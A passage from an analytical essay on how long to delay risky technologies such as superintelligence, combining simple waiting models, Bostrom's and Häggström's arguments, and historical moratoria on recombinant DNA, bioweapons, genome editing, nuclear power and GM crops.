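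Statistical studies also show mixed results. Manuel Funke, Moritz Schularick and Christoph Trebesch found that in twenty rich countries between 1870 and 2014, the far right's share of the vote rose by about 30% after financial crises. Ordinary recessions had no comparable effect, so a shrinking economy may be less harmful than a banking collapse that voters blame on the elite. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues reported in 2008 that rich countries are more often democratic, but that countries whose incomes grew faster were not more likely to become democratic. In sub-Saharan Africa, Markus Brückner and Antonio Ciccone found that democracy tended to improve after droughts reduced people's incomes.

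Stagnation is therefore a plausible but uncertain danger of a long delay, and it matters only if the technology would have made many people richer. A ban on a new biological weapon would hardly affect anyone's income. Holding back electricity for fifty years would have kept living standards down for two generations, and governments would have needed those people's support to continue the delay.

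## How long a delay is worth its cost

A delay makes people safer only if transition risk falls faster than background risk builds up. A short calculation gives the break-even point and the best length for the delay.

### A model of waiting

Suppose that introducing a technology today would carry a transition risk of p, and that this risk falls at a rate of g a year as people learn to handle the technology. Background risk is h a year. Suppose also that a successful introduction ends the background risk, as a well-behaved superintelligence might. If people wait T years, humanity's chance of surviving both the wait and the introduction is

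exp(−hT) · (1 − p·exp(−gT))

The first factor is the chance of getting through the wait, and the second is the chance that the introduction then goes well.

Take p = 20%, g = 2% and h = 0.1%. During the first year of waiting, the transition risk falls by about 0.4 percentage points, which is 2% of 20%. Background risk takes away about 0.08 points, which is 0.1% of the 80% chance of success that humanity already had. The year therefore adds about 0.32 points to the chance of survival. More generally, waiting helps at first only if

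g·p/(1 − p) > h

Each later year helps less, because 2% of a smaller risk is a smaller improvement, while the background risk stays the same. The gain and the loss are equal once the transition risk has fallen to

h/(g + h)

This is the best risk at which to launch. It does not depend on p, so a more dangerous technology calls for a longer wait, until its risk falls to the same level. The best wait is ln[p(g + h)/h]/g years, or zero if that is negative.

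| Yearly fall in transition risk (g) | Background risk per year (h) | Best launch risk | Best wait | Survival if launched now | Survival after the best wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.1% | 4.8% | 72 years | 80% | 88.6% |
| 0.5% | 0.1% | 16.7% | 36 years | 80% | 80.3% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 20% | None | 80% | 80% |

If people learn slowly, waiting 36 years raises the chance of survival by less than half a percentage point. If the background risk is five times higher, even fairly fast learning only just offsets it, so waiting doesn't improve the chance of survival.

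The exact length of the wait matters less than these rates. With g at 2% and h at 0.1%, a 30-year wait already achieves about three quarters of the possible gain, raising the chance of survival to 86.4%. That chance changes slowly for decades on either side of the best date, and falls back to 80% only after about 220 years.

### Binder's result

Binder's 2021 model has the same structure. It covers the deployment of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly whatever people can do with their minds. Binder's rule is to launch when the yearly percentage growth in the chance of success equals the yearly background risk of extinction. If the deployment risk falls by 10% a year and the background risk is 0.1% a year, the best launch risk is about 1%. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few per cent.

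The model also implies that if background risk never falls below some fixed level, even a launch that is 99% likely to kill everyone is better than never launching, because humanity will eventually die out without a launch. This follows only if nothing else can lower the background risk. If treaties or growing spending on safety could bring it steadily towards zero, people could wait much longer, or do without the technology.

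A government that cares mainly about its own survival will be less patient than humanity should be. If it puts its own chance of destruction at 1% a year, and the deployment risk falls by 10% a year, it would launch at a risk of about 9% instead of 1%. Binder infers that publishing a safety technique could increase existential risk by making a launch just safe enough to tempt such a government. This is true only if someone more careful would otherwise have launched first. If the same government would have launched a few years later anyway, at 9%, the technique only brings the launch forward and may reduce the risk.

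### Guesses at the rates

Nobody has measured g for any technology, and estimates of h differ by a factor of thirty depending on what they include. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) guesses that superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. It assumes that each further year of safety research lowers that chance by one percentage point, so the problem takes about fifty years to solve. Using Ord's estimates for asteroids, other natural disasters, nuclear war and environmental damage, it puts the background risk at 0.003% a year, about 1/300 of the yearly gain from research. At that rate, even a thousand-year delay would add only about three percentage points to the total risk.

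Other new technologies make a long delay riskier. Ord gives engineered pandemics a one in thirty chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century, and the remaining non-AI risks from human activity add up to slightly more. Together they come to about 8% per century, or 0.09% a year if we spread the risk evenly. At that rate, humanity would have about a 96% chance of surviving a fifty-year delay, which would still be worthwhile on the same guess about AI research. But the chance of surviving a thousand-year delay would be only about 41%. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* therefore supports a delay, but not one of many centuries. Spreading the risk evenly is a simplification, since a delay that also held back the means of engineering a plague would carry less risk.

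Bostrom's judgement in *Superintelligence* that background risk is low also faces a more speculative objection from Kenzi Amodei, reported in *Superintelligence 27*. Astronomers can detect roughly 10²² stars, and none shows any sign of a civilisation spreading through space, so Amodei argues that something must stop almost every star from producing one. If that obstacle still lies ahead of humanity, it is probably not a runaway AI, because an AI that colonised space would be as visible as a civilisation that did. Other dangers, including some that nobody has thought of, would then deserve more weight, and waiting would be riskier. But the obstacle may lie in the past, for instance if life rarely gets started at all. It could also still be AI, since an AI might destroy its makers without ever leaving their planet.

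### When nobody knows whether wisdom is growing

The table treats g as known, but the evidence on reasoning, morals and cooperation doesn't settle even whether g is positive or negative. Suppose people commit to a thirty-year delay, with h at 0.1% and p at 20%. If they know that g is 0.5%, their chance of survival is 80.3%, slightly better than the 80% from launching at once. If instead the transition risk is equally likely to fall by 2% a year or rise by 1% a year, the average is still a fall of 0.5%, but the chance of survival drops to 78.6%, which is worse than launching at once.

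The difference comes from compounding. A risk that falls by 2% a year drops by fewer percentage points each year, while one that rises by 1% a year climbs by more. After thirty years, the transition risk would be 11% if civilisation had improved and 27% if it had declined, which averages 19%. With a known g of 0.5%, it would be 17%. Decline would put the risk about ten points above that figure, while improvement would put it only about six points below.

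People do better if they can change course. Suppose that after five years they can tell which way the risk is moving, and that they launch immediately if it is rising. Their chance of survival on the declining path is then about 79%, compared with 71% under the thirty-year plan. If they still wait the full thirty years on the improving path, the average across the two paths rises from 78.6% to 82.5%. Waiting 72 years on the improving path raises that average to 83.6%. A conditional pause keeps this advantage over a fixed one as long as somebody checks the conditions and acts on the result.

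How soon people notice a decline therefore matters. If they took more than about 21 years to recognise it and launch, they would have done better not to start the thirty-year wait. Governments took much longer than that to act on leaded petrol and asbestos. A civilisation whose judgement was getting worse might also be slow to notice, and its leaders would find it hard to argue for releasing a dangerous technology quickly because they were becoming less competent to manage it. They would probably try to repair the institutions first, which makes sense if they can do it faster than the risk grows.

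### Future people and existing people

So far the only aim considered has been humanity's survival. This fits what Bostrom calls the impersonal perspective, which counts everyone who might ever live. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he argued that from this perspective even very long delays in technology can be best if they lower existential risk. Suppose that a humanity which survives the transition will last a billion equally valuable years. A 72-year delay that raises the chance of survival from 80% to 88.6% gives up 72 of those years but adds 86 million years to the expected future. Thorstad would question the billion years, but waiting would still be better even if the future were only a few thousand years long.

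Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the 2026 paper that compares humanity to a heart patient, instead takes a "person-affecting" perspective, which counts only people who already exist. Most of them will die of disease or old age, as about 170,000 people do every day, rather than in a global catastrophe. A delay that is short relative to human history could outlast them.

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. The average person alive today has roughly forty years left. He supposes that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing, so that everyone's yearly chance of dying would stay at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That chance is about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If launching has a chance x of killing everyone at once, it increases life expectancy when

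(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. If life afterwards were also twice as good, the threshold would be 98.6%.

The threshold depends almost entirely on the assumption about ageing. If superintelligence added only twenty years to people's lives, the threshold would be 33%. Bostrom cites a 2024 model by Charles Jones in which the extinction risk worth tolerating also rises greatly if AI can reduce mortality. The threshold applies only when the alternative is never to launch superintelligence, so it does not mean that people should accept a 90% risk today if the risk could soon be lower.

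### Why the best waits are short

Bostrom then lets people choose when to launch. The calculation is nearly the same as in the waiting model above, but each person's yearly chance of dying replaces the background risk to humanity. A remaining life of forty years corresponds to a 2.5% chance of death each year, which is 25 times the 0.1% used earlier. If safety improves by 2% a year, launching is best once the risk falls to about 54%, compared with 4.8% when the aim is for humanity to survive. Existing people would therefore gain nothing by postponing a launch with a 20% risk.

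The table compares the two aims. The waits for existing people are Bostrom's, and those for humanity come from the waiting model with a background risk of 0.1%. Bostrom included some rates of progress that may be unrealistically fast to show the full range.

| Yearly fall in transition risk | Starting risk 20%: best for humanity's survival | Starting risk 20%: best for existing people | Starting risk 50%: best for humanity's survival | Starting risk 50%: best for existing people |
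|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79 years | Launch now | 170 years | Launch now |
| 10% | 29 years | 8 months | 38 years | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 7.1 years | 2.6 years | 8.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 2.7 years | 1.3 years | 3.1 years | 1.7 years |

For existing people, a long wait is pointless if safety improves either very slowly or very quickly, because they would die before the wait achieved much or a short wait would be enough. Their longest worthwhile waits come when the starting risk is very high and progress is somewhere in between. For humanity's survival, the longest waits are justified when progress is slow, at these rates, because the background risk is low enough to leave time for even small improvements to add up.

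Someone might care about both humanity and their own life. With a 20% transition risk falling by 2% a year, the first year of waiting raises humanity's chance of survival by about 0.32 points. It lowers an average person's chance of living to see a successful launch by about 1.6 points, because a 2.5% risk of death outweighs the benefit of safer technology. That person should favour waiting only if they care about humanity's survival at least five times as much as about their own chance of a 1,400-year life. People who doubt that they want to live for 1,400 years could easily meet that condition.

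Bostrom finds that the best wait is longer if people care less about the distant future, because long lives are then worth less to them. With a 50% starting risk that falls by 1% a year, discounting each future year by 3% lengthens the best wait from zero to 29 years. But if life after superintelligence is twice as good as life now, people who discount the future also want that better life sooner, and the best wait in the same case returns to zero.

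He also allows for people who value a tenth extra century less than the first. With all three adjustments, a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year justifies waiting 8.4 years. The launch would then still have a 20.6% chance of killing everyone, so a plan that is best for existing people by this measure can be extremely dangerous.

Averages also hide disagreements among people alive today. If safety improves by 10% a year, then by the same formula a young person with sixty years left to live should wait until the risk is about 13%, while someone with five years left should accept about 65%. Poor and unhappy people also have less to lose and more to gain. Bostrom concludes that giving extra weight to the worst-off, as many theories of justice do, would bring the best launch date forward. He also notes that old people may prefer a later date for their grandchildren's sake, and that the grandchildren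 may want an earlier one to help their grandparents.

### Pausing once the technology exists

Safety research may go faster once the dangerous system exists, because researchers can then test it under restrictions and perhaps use it to help with the research. Before then, they have to work on weaker systems and guess what the final one will be like. Bostrom therefore distinguishes the years before AGI is possible from a deliberate pause between building it and putting it into general use.

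In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after the capability arrives, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five more years and 2% a year after that. If a system starts the pause with a 50% risk, the risk would be 26% after 1.3 years. Five more years would lower it only to 20%, while about 12% of people would die of ordinary causes. The best pause is 1.3 years if the starting risk is 20% or 50%, but 6.3 years if it is 80% or more.

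Bostrom finds that if people can also speed up the work that leads to AGI, they often should, because safety improves faster once the capability exists. He describes this strategy of hurrying to AGI and then pausing as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose AGI is five years away, the present risk is 50%, and safety improves by 5% a year until then. The best course would be to reach the capability immediately and then pause for the same 1.3 years.

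The advice depends on people actually pausing. Using the same rates, we can calculate the chance that an average person alive today survives to see a successful launch:

| | Pause of 1.3 years happens | No pause |
|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives immediately | 72% | 50% |
| AGI arrives in five years | 68% | 54% |

Hurrying is worse if the pause doesn't happen, so it is worth doing only if the chance of a pause is above about 55%. Even then it increases the danger to humanity as a whole, because the launch risk after the pause is 26% if people hurry, compared with 20% if they do not. Bostrom acknowledges that a pause could fail or do harm in many ways. The burst of fast progress is also an assumption, and without it there would be little reason to save the pause for the end.

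Safety tests make a pause more useful because people can act on the results. In another version of the model, nobody knows whether a new system's risk is 1%, 99% or something in between. Researchers test the system each time they cut its risk by a fifth, and it fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. The tests are crude, since a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone passes four times out of five.

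With AGI five years away and the rates above, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average launch risk from 20% to 17%. If AGI is already available and safety progress slows less quickly, testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years but raises the average risk from 15% to 17%. People benefit in both cases because they launch sooner after good results and wait longer after bad ones. Bostrom stresses that this works only if whoever controls the launch is willing to base the decision on the results.

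A medical breakthrough that did not depend on AGI would make longer pauses worthwhile. In the scenario where AGI is available and the starting risk is 50%, cutting people's death rate during the pause to the level Bostrom expects from superintelligence would lengthen the best pause from 1.3 to 6.3 years. The best pause would then be about 15 years if people discounted the future by 1.5% a year instead of 3%. *Superintelligence 27* similarly argued years earlier that people who care only about those now alive should become more afraid of a global catastrophe once they have a reasonable chance of very long lives, because they would then have much more to lose.

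### What Bostrom leaves out

Bostrom says he leaves the impersonal perspective to future work and sets aside "arcane" considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds and the possibility that people live in a simulation. He also says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In his models, a launch either succeeds or kills everyone. He points out that a misaligned superintelligence might spare some people, which would make an early launch look better. But survivors could also live under a permanent tyranny, and including an outcome worse than death would make an early launch look worse.

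The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, does not think the disclaimers are enough. He accuses Bostrom of setting up a "motte-and-bailey" defence, in which someone advances a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. He expects readers to conclude that humanity should hurry, while Bostrom can answer objections by saying he was only working out what one moral view implies. Häggström holds him responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first and leave the interests of future generations for later work, because a misaligned superintelligence might arrive before that work is done.

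This is partly unfair, since philosophers often examine one moral view at a time and Bostrom states in the paper's full title that it concerns existing people. But he does offer "swift to harbor, slow to berth" as a possible practical upshot, and the advice to reach the capability quickly depends heavily on leaving out future people. In the waiting model, with a 20% risk that falls by 2% a year, counting future people lengthens the best wait from zero to 72 years.

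Häggström's other objections apply even if only existing people count. Bostrom measures how long and how well these people live, but they also want other things, including a future for humanity after their own deaths. Häggström suspects that most people would refuse a chance to live to 1,000 if it came with even a 1% chance of everyone being killed. He thinks it would be unacceptably paternalistic to override that choice on the grounds that they are confused about what they really want.

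He also complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent. A heart patient decides whether to have the operation, whereas a company that launched superintelligence would decide for everyone on Earth. Häggström accepts that requiring every person to agree would amount to a ban, and asks instead for the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. A government that prevented a launch would also decide for others, including old and sick people who might choose the gamble. But those people would face a danger they already live with, while a launch would impose a new one on billions who had never agreed to it.

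## What past delays of technology achieved

Past delays are the closest thing to evidence of how fast a technology's transition risk falls while people wait. The same five questions apply to each: who delayed what, for how long, what people learned in the meantime, who evaded the restraint, and what people lost because of the delay.

### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different organisms. In the early 1970s the biochemist Paul Berg was making it at Stanford with a monkey virus that can cause tumours. A colleague, Robert Pollack, warned that *E. coli*, the bacterium most laboratories used, also lives in the human gut, so a strain that picked up tumour genes might infect the people working with it. Berg stopped because he could not rule this out. In 1973 other researchers found a much easier way to join DNA from any two organisms.

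Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to put off experiments that gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, or that linked DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The pause was to last until someone had evaluated the hazards better or found a way to stop such molecules spreading. Berg and his colleagues admitted that they were acting on potential rather than demonstrated risk, and that some worthwhile experiments would have to wait or might never happen.

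Seven months later, in February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to restart most of the work. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* sets out four levels of containment, matched to the estimated risk of each experiment. The main technical safeguard the scientists hoped to develop was bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. Experiments with the most dangerous pathogens and with toxin genes stayed on hold.

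The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the research, turned these ideas into guidelines in July 1976. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* explains that some experiments required weakened *E. coli*, of which only about one in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. Even at that rate, about 10,000 bacteria might survive a spill of one litre of dense culture, which can hold a trillion.

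During the seven months, scientists worked out how to do the experiments more carefully, but they did not find out how dangerous the experiments were. The Asilomar statement concedes that little was known about how long laboratory bacteria survived outside the lab. Scientists learned about the danger through years of work under the guidelines. *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) reported that scientists had done millions of experiments without any documented hazard to public health, and that most of this research was by then unregulated.

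The Asilomar pause probably prevented no disaster, since the danger turned out to be close to nil. In the case study *The Asilomar Conference*, Grace (2015) asks whether the precautions would have helped if the danger had been real. Suppose organisms escaped once a month and the new rules halved that rate. The rules would halve the harm if escapes caused only stomach aches, but if one escape could destroy civilisation, they would delay the catastrophe by only about a month. Grace does credit Asilomar with making laboratories safer in general, because many biochemists had moved into the field without learning how to handle microbes.

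Everyone seems to have observed the moratorium, but not everyone kept to the guidelines. In early 1977 Axel Ullrich, at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned the rat gene for insulin using a carrier molecule that an NIH committee had approved but the NIH director had not yet certified. Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?* describes the breach as inadvertent. Ullrich destroyed the bacteria and cloned the gene again with a certified carrier, though it was less safe. The heads of the laboratory announced the success in May without mentioning the first attempt. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that other scientists were asking how the Californians had been so quick when a Harvard group was taking much longer over similar work.

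The delay itself did little harm. Nobody was close to selling a product in 1974, and according to the National Library of Medicine's account, the moratorium slowed progress "briefly".

### Why the pause held, and whom it left out

The 1974 letter's signatories kept the list of forbidden experiments short, partly so that others would accept it, and a biologist who gave up those experiments still had plenty to do. The field was small, and many of its leading figures had signed. Scientists also feared that politicians would restrain them if they did not restrain themselves. On the last night at Asilomar, the law professor Roger Dworkin described what courts might do to a laboratory whose organisms hurt somebody, and Grace reports that this frightened many of his listeners into wanting rules.

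Most participants also thought that little money was at stake yet. Cobb (2025) recounts in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* that Berg was horrified to learn, a few weeks before the meeting, that two universities had secretly sought a patent on a key technique. Cobb thinks that if the participants had found out, the whole effort at self-regulation would have looked like a way of getting rich.

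Most of the people who decided whether the research was safe wanted to do it themselves. Pollack later said he would probably have rationalised away his concerns if his own work had been at stake. The organisers also kept ethical questions off the agenda. Berg and Singer defend this choice, saying that time was short and that human genetic engineering was too speculative to discuss in 1975. J. Benjamin Hurlbut, in an essay that the Center for Genetics and Society reposted in 2025, replies that scientists who govern themselves may win the public's acquiescence for a while but eventually create distrust.

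The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, did involve the public. It imposed its own moratorium and appointed a review board of mostly non-scientists. After months of hearings, the board recommended allowing the research with a few extra safeguards. This is only one case, but it is evidence against the fear that ordinary people would have banned research they did not understand.

The organisers also excluded military uses. They believed a new treaty had dealt with biological weapons, but Cobb notes that members of the Soviet delegation were involved in a secret programme to make them.

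### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in March 1975, a month after the Asilomar conference. Its members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. The United States had already renounced its own in 1969. The treaty has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

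The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then expanded its programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation set up in the early 1970s, and the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. Some of them made plague and anthrax bacteria that resisted antibiotics, which is close to what the 1974 letter had asked scientists not to do. The claim that observance of the moratorium was "universal" therefore applies only to scientists who published their work.

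In April 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

So firm evidence took about sixteen years to arrive. In the earlier example of two states that promise not to build a missile, detection that slow would raise the threshold for keeping the promise from 0.5 to about 0.96. Even this higher threshold assumes the rival would retaliate, and the United States showed no wish to resume making anthrax.

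Inspectors probably could not have solved the problem completely, because a vaccine factory and a weapons factory can use the same fermenters. Negotiators spent years on an inspection scheme, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would miss cheats while exposing commercial and military secrets. Cobb calls the convention "largely toothless". It has had some value as a norm, since no government now claims a right to biological weapons. But for its first two decades it held back the countries that obeyed it while the Soviet Union advanced its weapons program.

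### Heritable genome editing

CRISPR, a method for cutting DNA at a chosen point, made it practical to edit the genes of a human embryo. A child who develops from an edited embryo can pass the changes on. At an international summit of scientists in Washington in December 2015, the organisers declared that it would be irresponsible to create such a child until researchers had resolved the safety problems and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. Laboratories could go on editing embryos that nobody would implant.

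The restraint lasted three years. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. The organisers of the summit where he spoke condemned the work, as did much of the wider scientific community, according to the National Academies' *Statement on Call for Moratorium on and International Governance Framework* (2019). He had told several foreign scientists about his plans, and none of them stopped him. Pollack's phone call to Berg had been enough in a field where everyone cared what their colleagues thought, but similar informal pressure failed here.

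*The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Foong, 2025) reports that He Jiankui served three years in jail and has since returned to gene editing without the Chinese government's support. China also made implanting an edited embryo a crime. A later guideline, described in the Center for Genetics and Society's *China bans clinical research in germline genome editing as ‘irresponsible’*, forbids reproductive use and lists "broad social consensus" among the conditions that must be met before clinical research can be considered.

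Most other countries with a policy also forbid starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. The Genetic Literacy Project's *100+ countries have outlined legal restrictions on editing human embryos* (2021) describes a survey that found relevant laws or guidelines in 96 of 106 countries, of which 75 prohibited it. The Genetic Literacy Project's *Drawing a line* (2022) notes that the Oviedo Convention, a European treaty, binds 29 countries to a ban. The United States does not directly prohibit it, but since 2015 Congress has barred the country's drug regulator from considering applications for trials.

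During the wait, scientists have learned that cutting an embryo's DNA can delete long stretches or even a whole chromosome, and that an edited embryo may be a mosaic, in which only some cells carry the change. Newer "base editors" alter single letters without cutting both strands of the DNA. Knoepfler (2026), in *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries*, describes exciting results with base editing in human embryos and calls for a temporary moratorium on using it to make babies, partly because the science is moving so fast.

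Delaying embryo editing has probably done little harm so far. Couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can usually have their embryos tested and choose a healthy one. Editing would mainly help the few whose embryos would all be affected, for instance because both parents have cystic fibrosis. But a badly drafted ban can also prohibit other treatments. In the 1990s Cook-Deegan warned that Germany's law would block a technique for replacing a mother's faulty mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. Britain legalised the technique in 2015, and by July 2025 doctors there had reported eight births. The restriction Congress imposed prevents trials of it in the United States.

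In May 2025, three professional societies called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable genome editing. The International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy repeated the call that November in *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025), because companies had begun to promote such editing. Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, give three reasons for waiting at least ten years: little medical need, unproven safety, and unresolved questions of ethics and governance. Laboratory work could settle whether the editing is safe, but the ethical questions will stay open unless people use the ten years to resolve them.

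### Nuclear power and modified crops

People disagree about whether restraint on nuclear power did any good. Germany shut eight of its 17 reactors after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and closed the last three in 2023. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used hourly data from power plants to estimate which plants would have run if the first group of reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imported electricity made up most of the shortfall, at a cost of €3 billion to €8 billion a year. Most of that cost was the value they put on deaths from the added air pollution. An earlier version of their study estimated about 1,100 such deaths a year.

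The figure depends on how many deaths are attributed to a given amount of soot and how much money is assigned to each death. It also assumes that wind and solar power would have grown just as fast if the reactors had kept running. Defenders of the phase-out dispute this assumption because the anti-nuclear movement also campaigned for renewable energy, whose output in Germany roughly doubled between 2010 and 2017. The benefit of the phase-out, a lower chance of a severe accident, is hard to price because so few have occurred. Jarvis and his colleagues think the closures could be justified only by greatly exaggerating that danger.

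Countries that stopped building reactors also lost practice at it. In the United States, two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia started up in 2023 and 2024, after decades in which the country began almost no new ones. They were about seven years late and cost more than twice the original estimate. This fits Henrich's model, in which skill declines when the number of learners falls. A long delay can leave people less able to handle the technology when they return to it.

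European governments stopped approving new genetically modified crops from 1998 to 2004. Several said they were waiting for rules on labelling and tracing them. Europe adopted the rules and approvals resumed, but many of the same governments still opposed the crops, and European farmers still grow very few of them. Europe meanwhile kept importing modified soybeans for animal feed.

The evidence on the safety of genetically modified crops came largely from countries that had not delayed them. People in the Americas had been eating these crops for two decades by 2016, when the US National Academies reviewed hundreds of studies and found no evidence that they were more dangerous than other food. A region that delayed could easily learn about the crops' safety because others went ahead. A worldwide ban would have left people debating much the same evidence as in 1998.

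The most disputed estimate of the harm caused by delay concerns Golden Rice, which scientists modified to supply vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills children in poor countries. In 2014 Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman calculated that India had lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life over a decade because approval of the rice was delayed. They assumed the rice was ready from the early 2000s. The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover object that it was not ready, because breeders had trouble matching the yield of ordinary rice. The first version also contained very little of the nutrient, and a version with up to 23 times as much appeared only in 2005. So opponents of Golden Rice are responsible for some of the loss, but probably for much less than the full figure. They have certainly caused delay since then. The Philippines approved the rice for farmers in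 2021, but a court revoked the permit in 2024.

### Whether these cases are typical

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argues that people can hold back a valuable technology, contrary to a common assumption. Her examples include nuclear power, genetically modified food, human cloning and geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate). AI Impacts, a research group she helped to found, runs the *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain a great deal from a technology but held back because it would harm others. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, draws lessons from three of these cases: nuclear power, geoengineering and human challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine.

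The recombinant DNA moratorium looks unusual next to these. Most of the other restraints have lasted for decades, and nobody agreed at the start on what would end them. They often resulted from public opposition, cautious regulators or scientists' reluctance to study a subject, rather than from a decision to pause.

Some of the incentives may also have been weaker than they look. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* puts the value of geoengineering at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century. But that benefit would be spread over the whole world and would mostly come in the future. A government that went ahead today would receive a small share of it, and would take most of the blame if the weather turned bad. Holding back under those conditions is weak evidence that a company would give up a product that could make it rich next year.

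A collection of successful restraints leaves out the failures. In 1899, for example, governments meeting at The Hague agreed to a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons. France and Germany would not renew it in 1907, and in 1911 an Italian pilot bombed Ottoman troops in Libya from an aeroplane.

The evidence is also biased in the other direction, because technologies that nobody developed leave few records. A 1979 American regulation effectively stopped trials of vaccines against strep A, bacteria that kill roughly half a million people a year. Regulators withdrew the rule only in 2005. Few people outside medicine have heard of this delay, and there may be many like it. Restraint could therefore be both more common and more harmful than it seems from the famous cases.

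Collections of cases in which societies held back a technology are bound to include false alarms, such as the one over recombinant DNA, so someone who read only these might conclude that societies are too timid. The European Environment Agency's case studies have the opposite slant, and on their own would suggest that societies wait too long to act.

### A task to finish, or a society to improve

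Some of these restraints were meant to last until people had finished a task, while others depended on a change in society:

| Restraint | What was supposed to end it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA experiments, 1974 | Better evidence on the hazards, or a way to contain them | Most work resumed after seven months, under containment rules |
| New modified crops in Europe, 1998 | Rules on labelling and tracing | Approvals resumed in 2004, but much of the opposition remained |
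| US federal funding for research on in vitro fertilisation, 1970s | Review by an ethics board | The board closed in 1980, and Congress lifted the requirement in 1993 |
| Heritable genome editing, 2015 | Proven safety and broad societal consensus | Progress on safety, but no consensus |

Cook-Deegan's account of in vitro fertilisation research shows how a conditional ban can stay in place after its condition becomes impossible to meet. Under federal rules, the government could pay for such research only after an ethics board had reviewed it. The government then gave the board's budget to another commission, so nobody could meet the condition. Cook-Deegan remarks that "moratorium" sometimes means "a ban I don't want to call a ban". Private clinics carried on without federal money, and therefore without federal oversight.

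In the waiting model, the value of a delay depends on how quickly it reduces the transition risk. Suppose a technology has a 20% transition risk and the background risk is 0.1% a year. If a two-year project can halve the transition risk, finishing it raises the chance of survival from 80% to about 90%. If people instead wait for society to improve, and the transition risk falls by 2% a year, halving it takes 35 years and the chance of survival is 87%. If the transition risk falls by only 0.5% a year, halving it takes 139 years. The background risk accumulated over that time reduces the chance of survival to 78%, compared with 80% if they had gone ahead at the start.

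The clearest gains in these cases came from specific tasks, such as breeding weaker bacteria or finding a gentler way to edit DNA. A few institutions also improved. The NIH committee that wrote the rules for recombinant DNA lasted for decades and later reviewed the first human gene therapies. China now has a criminal law that it lacked in 2018. But people built the committee to finish a task, and China changed its law after a scandal, so neither is a case of society becoming wiser simply because time passed.

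The norm against biological weapons is the best candidate for a gain of that broader sort. Several great powers had biological weapons programmes in the mid-twentieth century, and a government that admitted to one today would be an outcast. Yet revulsion at germ warfare was already strong enough in 1925 for states to ban its use, and that revulsion did not stop the Soviet programme.

Genome editing is the only one of these cases in which scientists explicitly made a technology wait for society to reach agreement. Eleven years later, they still have no accepted way to tell whether society has agreed. In 2019 a group that included Berg proposed one solution in the journal *Nature*. Countries would ban heritable editing for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, any country could allow a particular use if it gave public notice, consulted other countries and judged that its own citizens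 broadly agreed.

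## Waiting for better institutions before building advanced AI

Collective wisdom has changed over decades and centuries, but most people who want to delay advanced AI ask for months or a few years. IQ scores rose by 0.28 points a year over the last century. Even at that rate, a two-year pause would add only about half a point.

If the transition to advanced AI carried a 20% risk that fell by 2% a year as society improved, the risk would still be 19.2% after two years. A six-month safety project that cut the original risk by a tenth would lower it to 18%, so a short pause is worth little unless people know how they will use it.

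A long delay gives slow trends time to have an effect, but it helps only if those trends run in the right direction and somebody enforces the delay throughout. Enforcement gets harder as researchers learn to train the same system with less computing power. If the number of chips needed halved every year, a system that required 100,000 chips at the start of a ban would need only about 100 after ten years. Inspectors would find 100 chips in one room much harder to detect than a data centre with 100,000.

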